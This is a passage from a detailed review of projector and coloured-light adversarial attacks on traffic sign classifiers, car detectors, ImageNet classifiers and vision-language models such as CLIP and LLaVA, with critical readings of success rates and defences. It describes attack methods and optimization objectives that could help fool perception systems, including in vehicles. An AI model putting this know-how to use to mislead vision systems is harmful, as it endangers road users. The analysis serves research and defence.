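| YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | 73.4% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | YOLOv3 | 98.7% | 96.3% | 32.0% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN | 51.4% | 13.4% | 44.0% | 35.6% | 4.9% |
| LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | 6.8% | 35.7% | 8.6% | 26.4% | 8.6% |
| YOLOv3 | Google Vision | 100.0% | 90.6% | 72.3% | 35.3% | 23.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | Google Vision | 100.0% | 98.9% | 65.9% | 33.6% | 16.7% |
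| GTSRB-CNN | Google Vision | 72.4% | 44.4% | 47.6% | 33.1% | 21.1% |
| LISA-CNN | Google Vision | 77.1% | 26.2% | 25.0% | 26.8% | 15.8% |

Projections computed for Mask R-CNN worked much better on YOLOv3 than the reverse. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that attackers do better when they optimize against complex models. They see the same pattern in the two classifiers, but the evidence there is less clear, since GTSRB-CNN's projections transferred better at 120, 300 and 440 lux, while LISA-CNN's transferred better at 180 and 600.

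The results for Google look alarming because the researchers counted the sign as detected even if the service gave it a confidence of just over 1%. But they tested only one frame per second, and only frames from within 6 metres, because the service missed most signs farther away even without an attack. Each rate is therefore based on at most about 260 frames, and usually far fewer. The researchers don't report how often the service missed the plain sign within 6 metres, and those misses may account for some of the 16 to 24% at 600 lux. The tests date from about 2020, and Google's models have presumably changed since.

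These videos also roughly substitute for the missing random-light baseline, since a projection computed for one network is just coloured light to a very different one. The optimization clearly mattered at 120 lux, where GTSRB-CNN missed the sign in 99.9% of frames with its own projection, 6.8% with LISA-CNN's and none with the two computed for the detectors. At 440 lux, however, it missed the sign in 43.7% of frames with its own projection and in 40.3% and 41.1% with the detectors' projections. At 600 lux, it missed the sign in 32.5% of frames with YOLOv3's projection but only 7.2% with its own.

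In the brighter settings, the optimization appears to have added little or nothing against GTSRB-CNN. The model may have been poor at recognizing this sign under the floodlight, whatever the projector showed. A video of the plain sign at each light level would have shown whether this was the case. By contrast, at 440 lux LISA-CNN missed the sign in 97.4% of frames with the projection optimized against it, but in only 36 to 41% with the others.

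### Three defences and a comparison that weakens one of them

Lovisotto and colleagues tested three defences on the two classifiers. One of them, SentiNet, is designed to catch stickers. It finds the region of a picture that contributes most to the label, cuts it out and pastes it onto other, harmless pictures. If their labels change too, SentiNet flags the region as an attack, because a small piece of an ordinary sign shouldn't change the labels of unrelated pictures. It also pastes in a meaningless pattern of the same shape, to check how much of the effect comes from just covering part of the picture.

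The projected pictures spread over the whole sign, so they contain no small decisive region. Between 93 and 100% of the attacked frames passed SentiNet, depending on the network and the light. The researchers say they used 100 frames per test, but percentages such as 93.19 can't come from 100 frames. They replaced the method SentiNet normally uses to find the decisive region, because on these tiny classifiers it could only divide the picture into a grid of 4 by 4 blocks.

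The second defence was input randomization, which randomly resizes and pads each picture before classification. The third was adversarial training, in which the network also trains on pictures altered with the one-line gradient method. The table gives the attack's success rate on GTSRB-CNN.

| Ambient light (lux) | No defence | Input randomization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 99.96% | 99.55% | 20.23% |
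| 180 | 90.53% | 90.02% | 23.57% |
| 300 | 56.51% | 86.78% | 48.18% |
| 440 | 56.34% | 82.96% | 40.24% |
| 600 | 12.79% | 51.37% | 10.91% |

Randomization didn't help in dim light, probably because the projected image had already been optimized to work at random sizes and positions. In brighter light, randomization made things worse. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the original classifiers were trained on too little variation, so resizing alone was enough to cause errors. With this defence, the attack on LISA-CNN succeeded in at least 95% of frames at every light level.

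Adversarial training looks much better. On LISA-CNN, it reduced the attack's success rate at 120 lux from 100% to 0.06% and kept it below 1% at all other light levels. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 0.39 percentage points for GTSRB-CNN and 0.35 for LISA-CNN. But the researchers tested the new networks with the old projections, and they acknowledge that the attacker had no chance to adapt. An attacker with white-box access would compute a new picture for the new network.

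Their transfer results cast further doubt on this defence. For comparison, they had also retrained both classifiers from scratch without adversarial pictures. The LISA-CNN retrained this way missed the sign in 0.0% of frames at every light level, just like the adversarially trained one. One retrained version of GTSRB-CNN missed the sign in 16.1% of frames at 120 lux and the other in none, but the main text and the appendix differ on which version was which. Either way, ordinary retraining cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 16.1% or less.

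Most of the apparent protection therefore comes from replacing the network that the attacker had studied, and adversarial training may have added nothing. The comparison also shows that the projected colours left enough of the sign visible for a small network to read it. The original LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN seem to have been unusually fragile, which is a reason for caution about all the other attacks tested on them.

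*Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) reports that randomization also changed the success rate of another light-based attack on traffic sign recognition only slightly. The researchers also tried a form of adversarial training designed for stickers. They suggest that it was less effective than it might have been because a sticker hides what is behind it, whereas light is added to what is already there.

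*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* mentions two defences that don't involve the network's training, which are barriers around signs that would make it harder to shine a light on them, and filters on cameras. A filter can remove infrared light, but a projector uses the same visible colours that the camera needs to read the sign.

### From a flat sign to the back of a car

A stop sign is flat, so a grid projected onto it still looks like a grid. On a car, the grid bends over the bumper and rear window, and the bending looks different from every viewpoint. In *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024) added a model of this bending and tried to hide a car from YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN. They used much the same colour model and loss as *SLAP*.

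The bending model is a thin-plate spline, a formula that describes how a thin metal sheet bends when it has to pass through certain fixed points. It moves a point (x, y) of the projected picture to

f(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φ(rᵢ), with φ(r) = r² · log r

The function f shifts, scales and slants the whole picture, while the sum bends it locally. Each rᵢ is the distance from (x, y) to one of a set of control points, and the weights wᵢ are chosen so that every control point ends up in the right place. To find these places, Zhou and colleagues projected a checkerboard onto the car, photographed it and marked the corners of the squares by hand in both the photograph and the original picture.

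During optimization, the program bends the pattern using a separate spline for each viewpoint, predicts its colours on the car, and pastes the result into photographs with different backgrounds. The gradient passes back through the colour model and the spline to the image sent to the projector, so the optimizer can account for distortions in both colour and shape.

The physical test used a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car in a lecture room. A projector 1.5 to 2.5 metres away cast a rectangular pattern onto the car, while an iPhone on a motorized rail filmed from up to 20 degrees to either side. The table gives the average share of frames in which the detector found no car at 1.5 metres.

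| Ambient light (lux) | YOLOv3, no attack | YOLOv3, attack | Mask R-CNN, no attack | Mask R-CNN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 59% | 26% | 46% |
| 200 | 0% | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| 500 | 0% | 23% | 25% | 18% |

The projection clearly caused YOLOv3's misses. It raised Mask R-CNN's miss rate by 20 percentage points at 100 lux and 6 at 200, but at 500 lux the network detected the toy car more often with the pattern than without it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that Mask R-CNN is consistently more resilient. The difference is even larger than it appears from the attack figures, because Mask R-CNN missed the car in more than a quarter of frames without the projection.

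The "up to 100%" in the paper's summary is for YOLOv3 at 100 lux, from 1.5 to 2 metres away and within 7.5 degrees of straight on. The paper also reports an average of about 96% for these distances and angles. If that average covers all three light levels, it is hard to reconcile with the 23% at 500 lux, since those angles make up more than a third of the range filmed.

The attack was much weaker than the one on the stop sign, where YOLOv3 missed the sign in 99.9% of frames at 180 lux. A likely reason is that the rectangle covered only part of the car and left the wheels, roof and outline visible. The camera also saw less of the pattern from one side. A lack of light can't be the main reason, because the projector's specifications suggest it could put at least 2,000 lux on the car from 1.5 metres, more than twice what Lovisotto and colleagues had. There is again no test with a random pattern,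 so it isn't clear how much the optimization or the bending model contributed.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that their distances correspond to 15 to 25 metres for a full-sized car. The geometry does scale this way, but the image would be much dimmer, because the same projector at ten times the distance would spread its light over a hundred times the area. They concede that the attack works only on objects that are still or moving slowly relative to the projector. Parked cars and traffic cones would be more realistic targets, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test the attack on a cone.

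### Detectors after YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN

These two detectors date from 2018 and 2017, and there seems to be no published test of a real projected image against a newer one. The closest recent work is *AdROD*, by Wu and colleagues. They include patterns projected onto stop signs among the attacks they want to defend against, but they used printed patches in their physical tests. The closest they came to testing a projection was using software to lay a semi-transparent pattern over the whole sign.

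For each frame, their defence uses a small network to produce ten different detectors by turning random numbers into slight changes to the original detector's weights. Each detector receives the picture with its pixels shuffled differently within small blocks, which it has been trained to handle. A pattern that hides the sign from one detector is therefore unlikely to hide it from all ten. The defence treats strong disagreement among them about whether an object is present as evidence of an attack.

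With overlays of up to 30% opacity, this worked better than all the other defences that Wu and colleagues tried, including a detector trained on stop signs with solid patches. That detector had done slightly better than *AdROD* against the solid patches it was trained on, so training on stickers again seems to prepare a network poorly for patterns that let the sign show through. Above 30% opacity, none of the defences worked well. It is uncertain how these figures would carry over to a projector, because a semi-transparent overlay can darken the paint, which projected light can't do.

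The continuous version of the defence processed only 5.4 frames a second on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, compared with about 67 for the unprotected detector. Wu and colleagues therefore also built a faster version that runs the extra detectors only when an object the car has been tracking suddenly disappears. This would be suited to defending against an attacker who switches on a projector while the car is approaching. If the projected image hides the sign from the start, however, the car never begins to track the sign, so the extra detectors are not triggered.

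## Projected patterns on everyday objects in the laboratory

Another line of projector research projects light onto everyday objects such as mugs, soft toys and envelopes, mostly indoors and within a metre or two of the projector. The first attack, in 2018, used a single coloured square. By 2026, attacks used faint patterns that fooled three classifiers from many camera positions. None of this work targeted object detectors.

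### One coloured square on a toy

Nichols and Jasper worked in an office where they had little control over the lighting. Their classifier, ResNet38, could recognise only the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. The projected picture was black except for one cell in a 32 by 32 grid, and a search chose that cell's position and colour. They tested every candidate physically by projecting it, photographing the scene with a webcam and scoring the photograph with the classifier.

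The attack cut the score for "horse" from 98% to 22% on a printed picture of a horse. On a yellow toy car, the score for "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and "truck" became the top label with 57%.

But the researchers found that moving or turning an object could change the scores a lot even without added light. For the next round, they projected a white background instead of a black one, dimmed the projector with a filter and blocked stray reflections with foam. They placed each of ten figurines where the classifier scored it best, then compared plain white light, white light with a random square and white light with an optimized square. The table gives the average score for the correct class.

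| Figurine | Room light only | Plain white light | Random square | Squares from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 99.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Airplane | 100.0% | 15.1% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Dog | 99.3% | 51.2% | 48.2% | 38.6% |
| Deer | 99.9% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 47.3% |
| Truck | 100.0% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% |

The other four figurines (car, bird, horse and ship) scored about 100% under every kind of light. Where light lowered a figurine's score, plain white light caused nearly all of the drop, which isn't surprising given that the square took up only a thousandth of the projected picture.

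The last column slightly understates how well the search performed, because it averages all 200 photographs taken during the search, including the early random ones. Using the lowest score from each search would overstate its performance, since the other conditions had only 20 photographs each. Projecting the best square another 20 times would have allowed a fair comparison.

The results also varied between toys. The yellow car was no longer available, and every attack failed on the red car that replaced it. Every attack also failed on the horse figurine, although the printed horse had been easy to attack.

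The square did poorly against better classifiers. Huang and Ling (2020) tested it on three ImageNet classifiers in *SPAA*. A single projected pixel had no effect, and a square of 41 by 41 pixels in a 256 by 256 picture caused errors on only one to three of 13 scenes, depending on the classifier.

### The colours a projector can produce on a surface

Gnanasambandam and colleagues replaced this trial and error with a model of the projector and the scene, so that they could compute a pattern and project it once. For each pixel, their method, OPAD, predicts the recorded colour g from the projector's input f:

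g = V · M(f) + b

The input f consists of three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue. M is the projector's response curve, which is highly nonlinear and converts each number into an amount of light. V is the three-by-three matrix that mixes the projected colours, and b is the contribution of ambient light. M depends only on the projector, while V and b vary from point to point on the object.

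Six photographs are enough to estimate all of this. Four show how the colours mix, with the projector displaying a plain grey and then raising red, green and blue one at a time. The other two, of a brighter grey and a picture containing all 256 brightness levels, are used to estimate the response curve.

The model also determines which colour changes are possible. The projector's possible inputs form a cube with one axis for each colour. M stretches this cube into a box, V slants and squeezes the box, and b shifts it. The resulting shape contains every colour the camera can record at that point. The attack starts from an even grey light, so subtracting the colour recorded under that light gives the set of achievable changes, which Gnanasambandam and colleagues call Ω.

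In the earlier stop sign examples, the exposure is 2 and the ambient light is 100 units. If the projector can add between 0 and 60 units and starts with a grey light of 30, the camera records white paint that reflects 90% of the light as 234. The projector can lower this value to 180 or raise it to 255, where it clips. Red paint that reflects 5% of blue light records as 13 in the blue channel, and the projector can only move that value between 10 and 16. The projector therefore can't produce a pattern that needs the blue value there to change by 20, whatever algorithm is used.

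OPAD builds this limit into the search. It takes one step of an ordinary digital attack, calculates the projector input that would produce the new colours, and clips that input to the range from 0 to 1. It then converts the clipped input back into recorded colours and takes the next step from there.

To explain why some objects resist every attack, Gnanasambandam and colleagues consider a simple classifier with two labels. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses the label by whether the total is positive or negative. Each pixel can change that total only by a limited amount, because its colour must stay within the achievable set. If these limits add up to less than the size of the total for the unattacked object, the label can't change. A saturated or reflective surface makes the set almost flat, so little change is possible.

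Real image classifiers are more complex. For them, the model still shows which colours the projector can produce, but not whether some combination of those colours would cause an error. Gnanasambandam and colleagues claim to know exactly which objects can be attacked, which is more than the theory establishes.

### Thirty-one successes in 64 attempts

The researchers tested OPAD on a cardigan, a basketball, a mug and a teddy bear. For each object, they tried to make two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, output each of four chosen labels, and they limited the size of the change in two ways. Of the resulting 64 attacks, 31 succeeded.

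| Object | "Poncho" | "Wool" | "Buckler" (a small shield) | "Whiskey jug" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardigan | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 |
| Basketball | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 16 |
| Mug | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 16 |
| Teddy bear | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 16 |

Random light would rarely produce one particular label out of 1,000, so the successes here can be attributed to optimization much more than those with the CIFAR-10 toys. The classifier mattered less than the object, with 17 successes out of 32 on VGG-16 and 14 on ResNet-50.

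Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute the differences between objects to their surfaces. That fits the cardigan, but they also list fabric among the easy materials, and the teddy bear, presumably made of plush, did worst. The labels seem to matter too, since six of the seven successes on the mug and the teddy bear had the mug classified as a jug or the bear as wool, both close to correct. Comparing each object's achievable set with its success count would have tested the theory better.

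There is stronger evidence that the detailed projector model helps. The researchers tried to make a classifier label a book as each of 15 randomly chosen things, such as a black swan or a microphone. OPAD succeeded with ten of them. An older method, which applies a single colour correction to the whole scene, succeeded with only three, all among OPAD's ten.

They also made GTSRB-CNN classify a metal stop sign outdoors as a speed limit of 30. In further tests on such a sign, the attack still worked after they moved the camera by 30 degrees and at most sensitivity settings. It failed when the sign became too small in the picture, and at the highest sensitivity, where many pixels clipped. These are single demonstrations with no success rate.

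### The case against an invisible pattern

A digital attack only has to change the image enough to change its label. According to Gnanasambandam and colleagues, a projected pattern also has to be strong enough to compensate for losses from the projector, the surface and blur. Getting the book classified as "pretzel" required a stronger pattern than getting it classified as "comic book", but both patterns were visible.

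This is a good reason to expect visible patterns, but it doesn't prove that every pattern must be visible. A very faint pattern might be enough if the surface responds well and the wrong label is already close to the right one.

The researchers derive two defences from their model and leave both to future work. One is to arrange the scene so that the object's key features are nearly saturated, because added light can't brighten a pixel that is already at its maximum. However, saturation also erases detail that the classifier needs, and a camera that shortens its exposure would undo the effect. The other is for the defender to constantly project their own patterns onto the object. This would probably help much as brighter ambient light does, by reducing the attacker's share of the total light.

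### A neural network that predicts the photograph

A few months before OPAD appeared, Huang and Ling had set out to make the pattern faint. They trained a neural network to predict the photograph that any projected picture would produce, instead of writing down equations for the projector. One part of the network bends the projected picture to match the camera's view of the object, and the other predicts the colours. A mask marks where the projector's light reaches directly, so the optimizer doesn't rely on a pattern in a shadow. An older two-step method, which designs the attack on the photograph and then looks for a projection to match, relied on a pattern in the shadow of a bucket.

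The researchers built 13 scenes, with the projector and camera about 1.5 metres from the object. For each scene, they projected and photographed 500 training pictures in three minutes, then trained the network for about six and a half minutes on three graphics cards. The camera stayed in one place. The targets were the ImageNet classifiers Inception v3, ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

The attack starts from plain grey light and takes 50 steps. If the predicted confidence in the wrong label is below 90%, or the predicted change to the photograph is smaller than a set minimum, the next step strengthens the attack. Otherwise, it makes the pattern fainter.

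The attack requires a minimum change, even though the aim is a faint pattern, because a pattern that barely works in the prediction often fails when projected. The predictions were not very precise. On colourful test pictures, they differed from the real photographs by 10.5 on average, about as much as the finished attacks changed the photographs (6 to 12 on the same scale). The attack patterns were probably easier to predict than the test pictures because they were fainter.

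The table shows how often the attack forced a chosen label as the researchers raised the minimum. Each percentage comes from 130 attempts, with ten labels for each of the 13 scenes. The last column gives ΔE, a measure of how different two colours look to people. People can generally just notice a difference of about 1 between adjacent colours.

| Minimum change | Inception v3 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Average ΔE |
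|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.5% | 73.1% | 69.2% | 2.6–2.8 |
| 7 | 67.7% | 92.3% | 83.1% | 3.1–3.4 |
| 9 | 76.2% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 3.8–4.2 |
| 11 | 76.9% | 97.7% | 94.6% | 4.4–4.8 |

More visible patterns thus work better, but the gains shrink. Going from 9 to 11 adds less than 5 points on any classifier.

When any wrong label counted, Huang and Ling's attack succeeded on all 13 scenes at nearly every setting. At its faintest setting, it did as well as the two-step method, whose patterns were about equally faint. Both succeeded on 11 of the 13 scenes against Inception v3 and on all 13 against the other two models. Huang and Ling's attack had a large advantage over the two-step method only when the attacker chose the label. The two-step method forced the chosen label in 20 to 41% of attempts. Huang and Ling say that they clearly outperform other methods for both kinds of attack.

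They also concede that their attack is sensitive to ambient light, and they don't say how bright the room was.

### One colour over the whole object

Hu, Shi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Color Projection*, argue that irregular patterns make people suspicious and that a plain colour looks more natural. Their black-box attack projects a polygon of a single colour, and they use particle swarm optimisation to choose its corners, colour and intensity.

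The reported success rates are 97.60% on stored ImageNet pictures, 100% indoors and 82.14% outdoors. The outdoor rate is consistent with 23 successes in 28 photographs, or a multiple of that. The digital and physical rates are for rather different attacks. In software, the polygon had four corners and could cover part of the object, while the real projection covered the whole object to look less conspicuous.

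With full coverage, only the colour and intensity are left to search over. The attack then resembles the plain white light that had disrupted recognition of the toys, so many colours might work without any search.

### One pattern for three classifiers

*CAPAA* keeps the learned projector model but attacks three classifiers at once, again ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception v3. Each step follows the sum of their gradients to lower the correct label's score on all three. The method also multiplies the gradient by an attention map, which marks the regions that matter most to the classifiers. This keeps most of the pattern on the object rather than on the background, where it may disappear from view when the camera moves.

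The researchers tested ten objects with seven camera settings: the original view, views from 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and slightly longer and shorter focal lengths. Any wrong label counted as a success. The table gives success rates averaged over four limits on the patterns' visibility, along with ΔE for the faintest and strongest patterns.

| Attack | Success rate | ΔE, faintest | ΔE, strongest |
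|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Ling's method | 64.68% | 2.25 | 4.63 |
| One classifier, with attention | 61.75% | 2.09 | 3.92 |
| Three classifiers, no attention | 82.02% | 2.29 | 4.66 |
| Three classifiers, with attention | 82.02% | 2.10 | 3.83 |

The researchers added the attention map to make the attack more robust to camera movement. It didn't raise the success rate, but it made the patterns fainter.

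The comparison with Huang and Ling's method may also be less favourable to *CAPAA* than it looks. The researchers say they let the older method attack each classifier individually, which should give it an advantage. With ten objects, seven views and three classifiers, this would produce 210 results for each visibility limit. But some of the percentages reported for the older method are impossible with 210 results, while all of them are possible with 630. This suggests that the researchers tested each pattern on all three classifiers, including two it wasn't made for. If so, much of the 17-point gap arises because the older method's patterns transfer poorly to other classifiers, rather than because they are weak against the classifier they were made for.

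The patterns from *CAPAA* transfer only slightly better than the older method's to classifiers that weren't used in the optimization, although the name stands for "classifier-agnostic" attack. They succeeded on 29% of photographs with Swin, 39% with ConvNeXt, 51% with EfficientNet and 58% with MobileNetV3, which is 2 to 4 percentage points more than the older method. The supplement doesn't report how often these four models mislabelled the objects under plain grey light.

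The camera's position still mattered a lot in a small extra test, in which the researchers used a teddy bear and added a vision transformer to the three targets. From the original position, 15 of 16 attacks succeeded, but the average success rate over several positions was 48.75%. The transformer made errors in three of four attempts from the original position and apparently in three of 20 over all positions, which is consistent with the attack never fooling it from a new position.

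### Eighteen views of the same object

*VIPA* therefore optimizes over camera positions as well as classifiers. The earlier network could predict the scene only from the camera position used in its training. *VIPA* builds a three-dimensional model by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged discs. Each disc has a position, orientation, size and opacity, and a colour and roughness that determine how it reflects light. The program can then predict how the object will look from new positions under any projected pattern.

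The researchers photographed each object from 18 positions and searched for one pattern that lowered the correct label's average score across all 18 views and three classifiers. The classifiers were Inception v3, ConvNeXt v2 (from 2023) and an early vision transformer. The method is a form of expectation over transformation, with the views taken from a measured model of the scene.

They tested each of five objects from 20 new positions. For the envelope, the camera was 63 to 75 centimetres away and up to 57 degrees to one side. The table gives average success rates for *VIPA* and for Huang and Ling's method, which made a separate pattern for each classifier.

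| Object | Any wrong label, *VIPA* | Any wrong label, older method | Chosen label | Chosen label, *VIPA* | Chosen label, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey | 91.1% | 70.0% | Sweatshirt | 55.6% | 5.0% |
| Envelope | 76.1% | 62.8% | File | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Water jug | 73.3% | 59.4% | Coffeepot | 17.8% | 6.1% |
| Wardrobe | 70.6% | 52.8% | Barrel | 18.3% | 4.4% |
| Hair spray | 63.3% | 46.7% | Cocktail shaker | 40.0% | 12.8% |
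| Average | 74.9% | 58.3% | | 32.0% | 7.2% |

*CAPAA* reported average success rates of 56.9% for causing any wrong label and 18.8% for causing a chosen one. The patterns were much fainter than in the earlier studies, with a ΔE of about 1.6 for *VIPA* and 1.6 to 2.0 for the other two.

The success rates for causing any wrong label are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers defined the correct label as the one each classifier gave most often under grey light. If a classifier gave a different label from some angle even without the pattern, that view counted as a success. They don't report how often this happened in the test views. All the methods faced the same views, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the rates.

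The best evidence for the method is a separate test in which the researchers varied the number of views used in the optimization. The attack succeeded on 50.7% of photographs with one view, 68.5% with five, 79.3% with nine and 90.9% with 18, while ΔE increased only from 1.45 to 1.62. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, the success rate rose from 10.2% to 51.5%.

This test used three new scenes because the researchers had already dismantled the original five. The full attack did 16 points better on the new scenes than on the original five. The choice of objects can therefore affect the result about as much as the whole improvement over Huang and Ling's method.

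The attack failed on some objects. A basketball with dark brown and black areas absorbed too much of the projected light for the program to build a good model of it. A potted plant didn't work because its leaves hid one another from different angles. No method could get a teddy bear classified as sunscreen. The attack also takes 45 minutes to an hour of computing per object, and even a slight movement of the object can force the researchers to start again.

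### The room, the camera and the viewer

None of the studies gives the ambient light in lux, but the projector may well have been the main source of light. Gnanasambandam and colleagues used a 3,600-lumen projector and, for the stop sign, started from a grey level of 140 out of 255. On a typical projector, that grey produces about a quarter of the full output. Spread over one square metre, this light would add about 960 lux, two to three times what ordinary office lighting provides.

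The studies that report ΔE compare the patterned object with the same object under plain grey light, so the figure leaves out the effect of the grey light itself. This matters for the claims about stealth, because a person in the room would see the projector light up the object even if the pattern was too faint to notice. The published measures also come from camera images and formulas, not from people who looked at the scene.

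The attackers in these experiments also had unusually good access to the target camera. Huang and Ling used the same camera, in the same position, to train their projector model and to take the test pictures. *CAPAA* and *VIPA* also used the same camera for both, but moved it for testing. Lovisotto and colleagues' test, in which they hid a stop sign, was more realistic because they measured the colours with a webcam and filmed the attack with a phone.

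Tests on a fixed scene don't establish whether a pattern would still work if a cloud covered the sun, the target moved or the attacker had never used the camera. They also leave out finding the object, because the researchers had already placed it in front of the camera. All the classifiers in these tests choose from a fixed list of labels, unlike newer models that can describe a picture in words.

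## Coloured light against vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text, so it has no fixed list of labels. CLIP, the best-known design, has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same for a phrase. To label a picture, the user supplies candidate phrases, and the model computes how similar the picture's numbers are to those of each phrase. A formula called softmax converts the similarities z into probabilities:

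p(phrase k) = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z) over all phrases)

If "banana" scores 3, "bicycle" 1 and "kite" 0, the probability of "banana" is 84%. If coloured light lowers "banana" to 1 and raises "bicycle" to 2, "bicycle" becomes the most probable label, at 67%. Models that write captions or answer questions, such as LLaVA, pass the image encoder's output to a language model, which writes the text. Light that distorts this output can therefore affect anything the model writes about the picture.

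### A triangle defined by nine numbers

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues published the multimodal semantic lighting attack (MSLA), which is meant to mislead vision-language models with a triangle of coloured light. The triangle's corners lie on a circle, as in the earlier attack with a mirror, but each corner has its own angle, so the triangle can have any shape. The attack has nine parameters: two for the circle's centre, one for its radius, three for the corners and three for the colour. The radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle can cover at most about 5% of a square picture.

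The researchers set the triangle's opacity at 0.5 because, in trial runs, the attack had little effect below 0.3 and improved little above 0.5. They describe opacity as how strongly the colour covers the picture, so the software probably blends the triangle's colour with the picture's. As in the mirror study, this blending could darken a surface, which a flashlight cannot do.

A genetic algorithm looks for the triangle with the lowest value of

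log( p(true label) + ε ) − H

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many labels. The search therefore favours triangles that make the true label improbable and spread the remaining probability across the other labels. It ends when the true label no longer ranks first, or after 200 generations of 50 triangles, for a maximum of 10,000 queries per picture. Zhao and colleagues don't report the average number.

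They also compared this formula with simpler ones. Adding the entropy lowered the models' accuracy by another 2 to 5 percentage points. Using the logarithm instead of the plain probability lowered it by 3 to 14 points, which is odd because their algorithm selects triangles by comparing scores, and taking a logarithm doesn't change which of two scores is lower. Perhaps they minimized the similarity score itself, as one phrase in their text suggests. Otherwise the difference must come from chance or another change between runs.

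### Labelling pictures

Zhao and colleagues took their pictures and most of their procedure from *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a purely digital study. It used 300 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with ten for each of 30 kinds of object. The models had to choose among 80 labels.

Instead of drawing a patch, Liu and colleagues changed the lighting of the whole scene. They placed three simulated lamps in the picture, each with a position (x, y), an intensity I and a radius r. The light from one lamp at a point z is

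I · exp( −‖z − (x, y)‖² / 2r² )

so it is strongest at the centre and fades smoothly. The contributions of the three lamps add up to a map of light, and IC-Light, an image generator trained to relight photographs, redraws the picture to match. An evolutionary search then adjusts the lamps over 200 rounds of 20 candidates. It also tries to keep the picture similar to the original and the lamps apart.

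The table gives the share of pictures that four versions of CLIP labelled correctly. The second and third rows give the results for the round patch of light and the triangular shadow that earlier researchers used on traffic signs.

| Added light or shade | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Round patch, optimized | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
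| Shadow, optimized | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| Three lamps, random | 71% | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Three lamps, optimized | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Coloured triangle, optimized | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

The triangle was clearly the most damaging, causing errors on roughly 63 to 88% of the pictures that the models had labelled correctly before. But its search could try up to 10,000 candidates per picture, compared with 4,000 for the lamps, so some of its advantage may come from the larger search.

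The random lamps are the only random-light baseline here. They account for about half of the drop in accuracy on OpenCLIP and Meta-CLIP, more than half on OpenAI CLIP and about a third on EVA-CLIP. These figures may still overstate the effect of light, because IC-Light redraws the picture and can lose or change details. Redrawing the picture under its original lighting would have shown how much damage the redrawing does.

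Zhao and colleagues repeat Liu and colleagues' figures for the other attacks but leave out those for random lamps and the ratings of how natural the pictures look. They also didn't test random triangles. In the earlier study, GPT-4o rated the original photographs at 3.65 on a four-point scale and those with optimized lamps at 2.11 to 2.17. On OpenCLIP, the lamps and the shadows received the same score.

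The old attacks on traffic signs seem to do little to these newer models, though this may be partly because the test pictures were very different. The optimized shadow fooled the small sign classifiers on more than 90% of pictures but lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 3 to 16 points. A shadow can easily cover most of a digit on a tiny cut-out of a sign, whereas a COCO photograph shows a whole scene, and most of COCO's 80 labels are hard to confuse with one another.

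The mirror attack is a closer comparison, since its optimized triangles fooled older ImageNet classifiers on about 95% or more of pictures. But it allowed a higher opacity, and ImageNet has 1,000 labels, many of them for similar things. No one seems to have run the same attack on both kinds of model with the same pictures and labels, which would be needed to find out whether training on text makes a model harder to mislead.

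### Captions and answers

For captions and questions, both groups reused the pictures they had computed against CLIP's image encoders and tested whether the attack transferred, instead of optimizing the light against the models that write the text. This is a fairly easy kind of transfer, because they matched each target with the CLIP version it uses as its image encoder. The targets, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters, were LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6, OpenFlamingo, two versions of BLIP-2, and InstructBLIP.

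GPT-4 judged how well each caption fitted the picture and whether each answer was correct. The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from the published scores.

| Added light or shade | Captions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 60.3% |
| Round patch, optimized | 72.1% | 57.5% |
| Shadow, optimized | 70.1% | 56.8% |
| Three lamps, random | 68.4% | 50.8% |
| Three lamps, optimized | 60.9% | 37.5% |
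| Coloured triangle, optimized | 52.9% | 14.0% |

The triangle harmed the answers much more than the captions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that answering questions depends more on exact visual detail than captioning does. Scoring may also contribute to the gap, because a caption with one wrong object can still earn partial credit, while a short answer is either right or wrong.

Some of the errors are drastic, such as one model describing a tyre as a pink umbrella and another counting about 100 bears instead of three. OpenFlamingo's share of correct answers fell from 45% to 3%. That is surprisingly low, since guessing would get about half of any yes-or-no questions right. The published examples include such a question, but Zhao and colleagues don't say how many there were.

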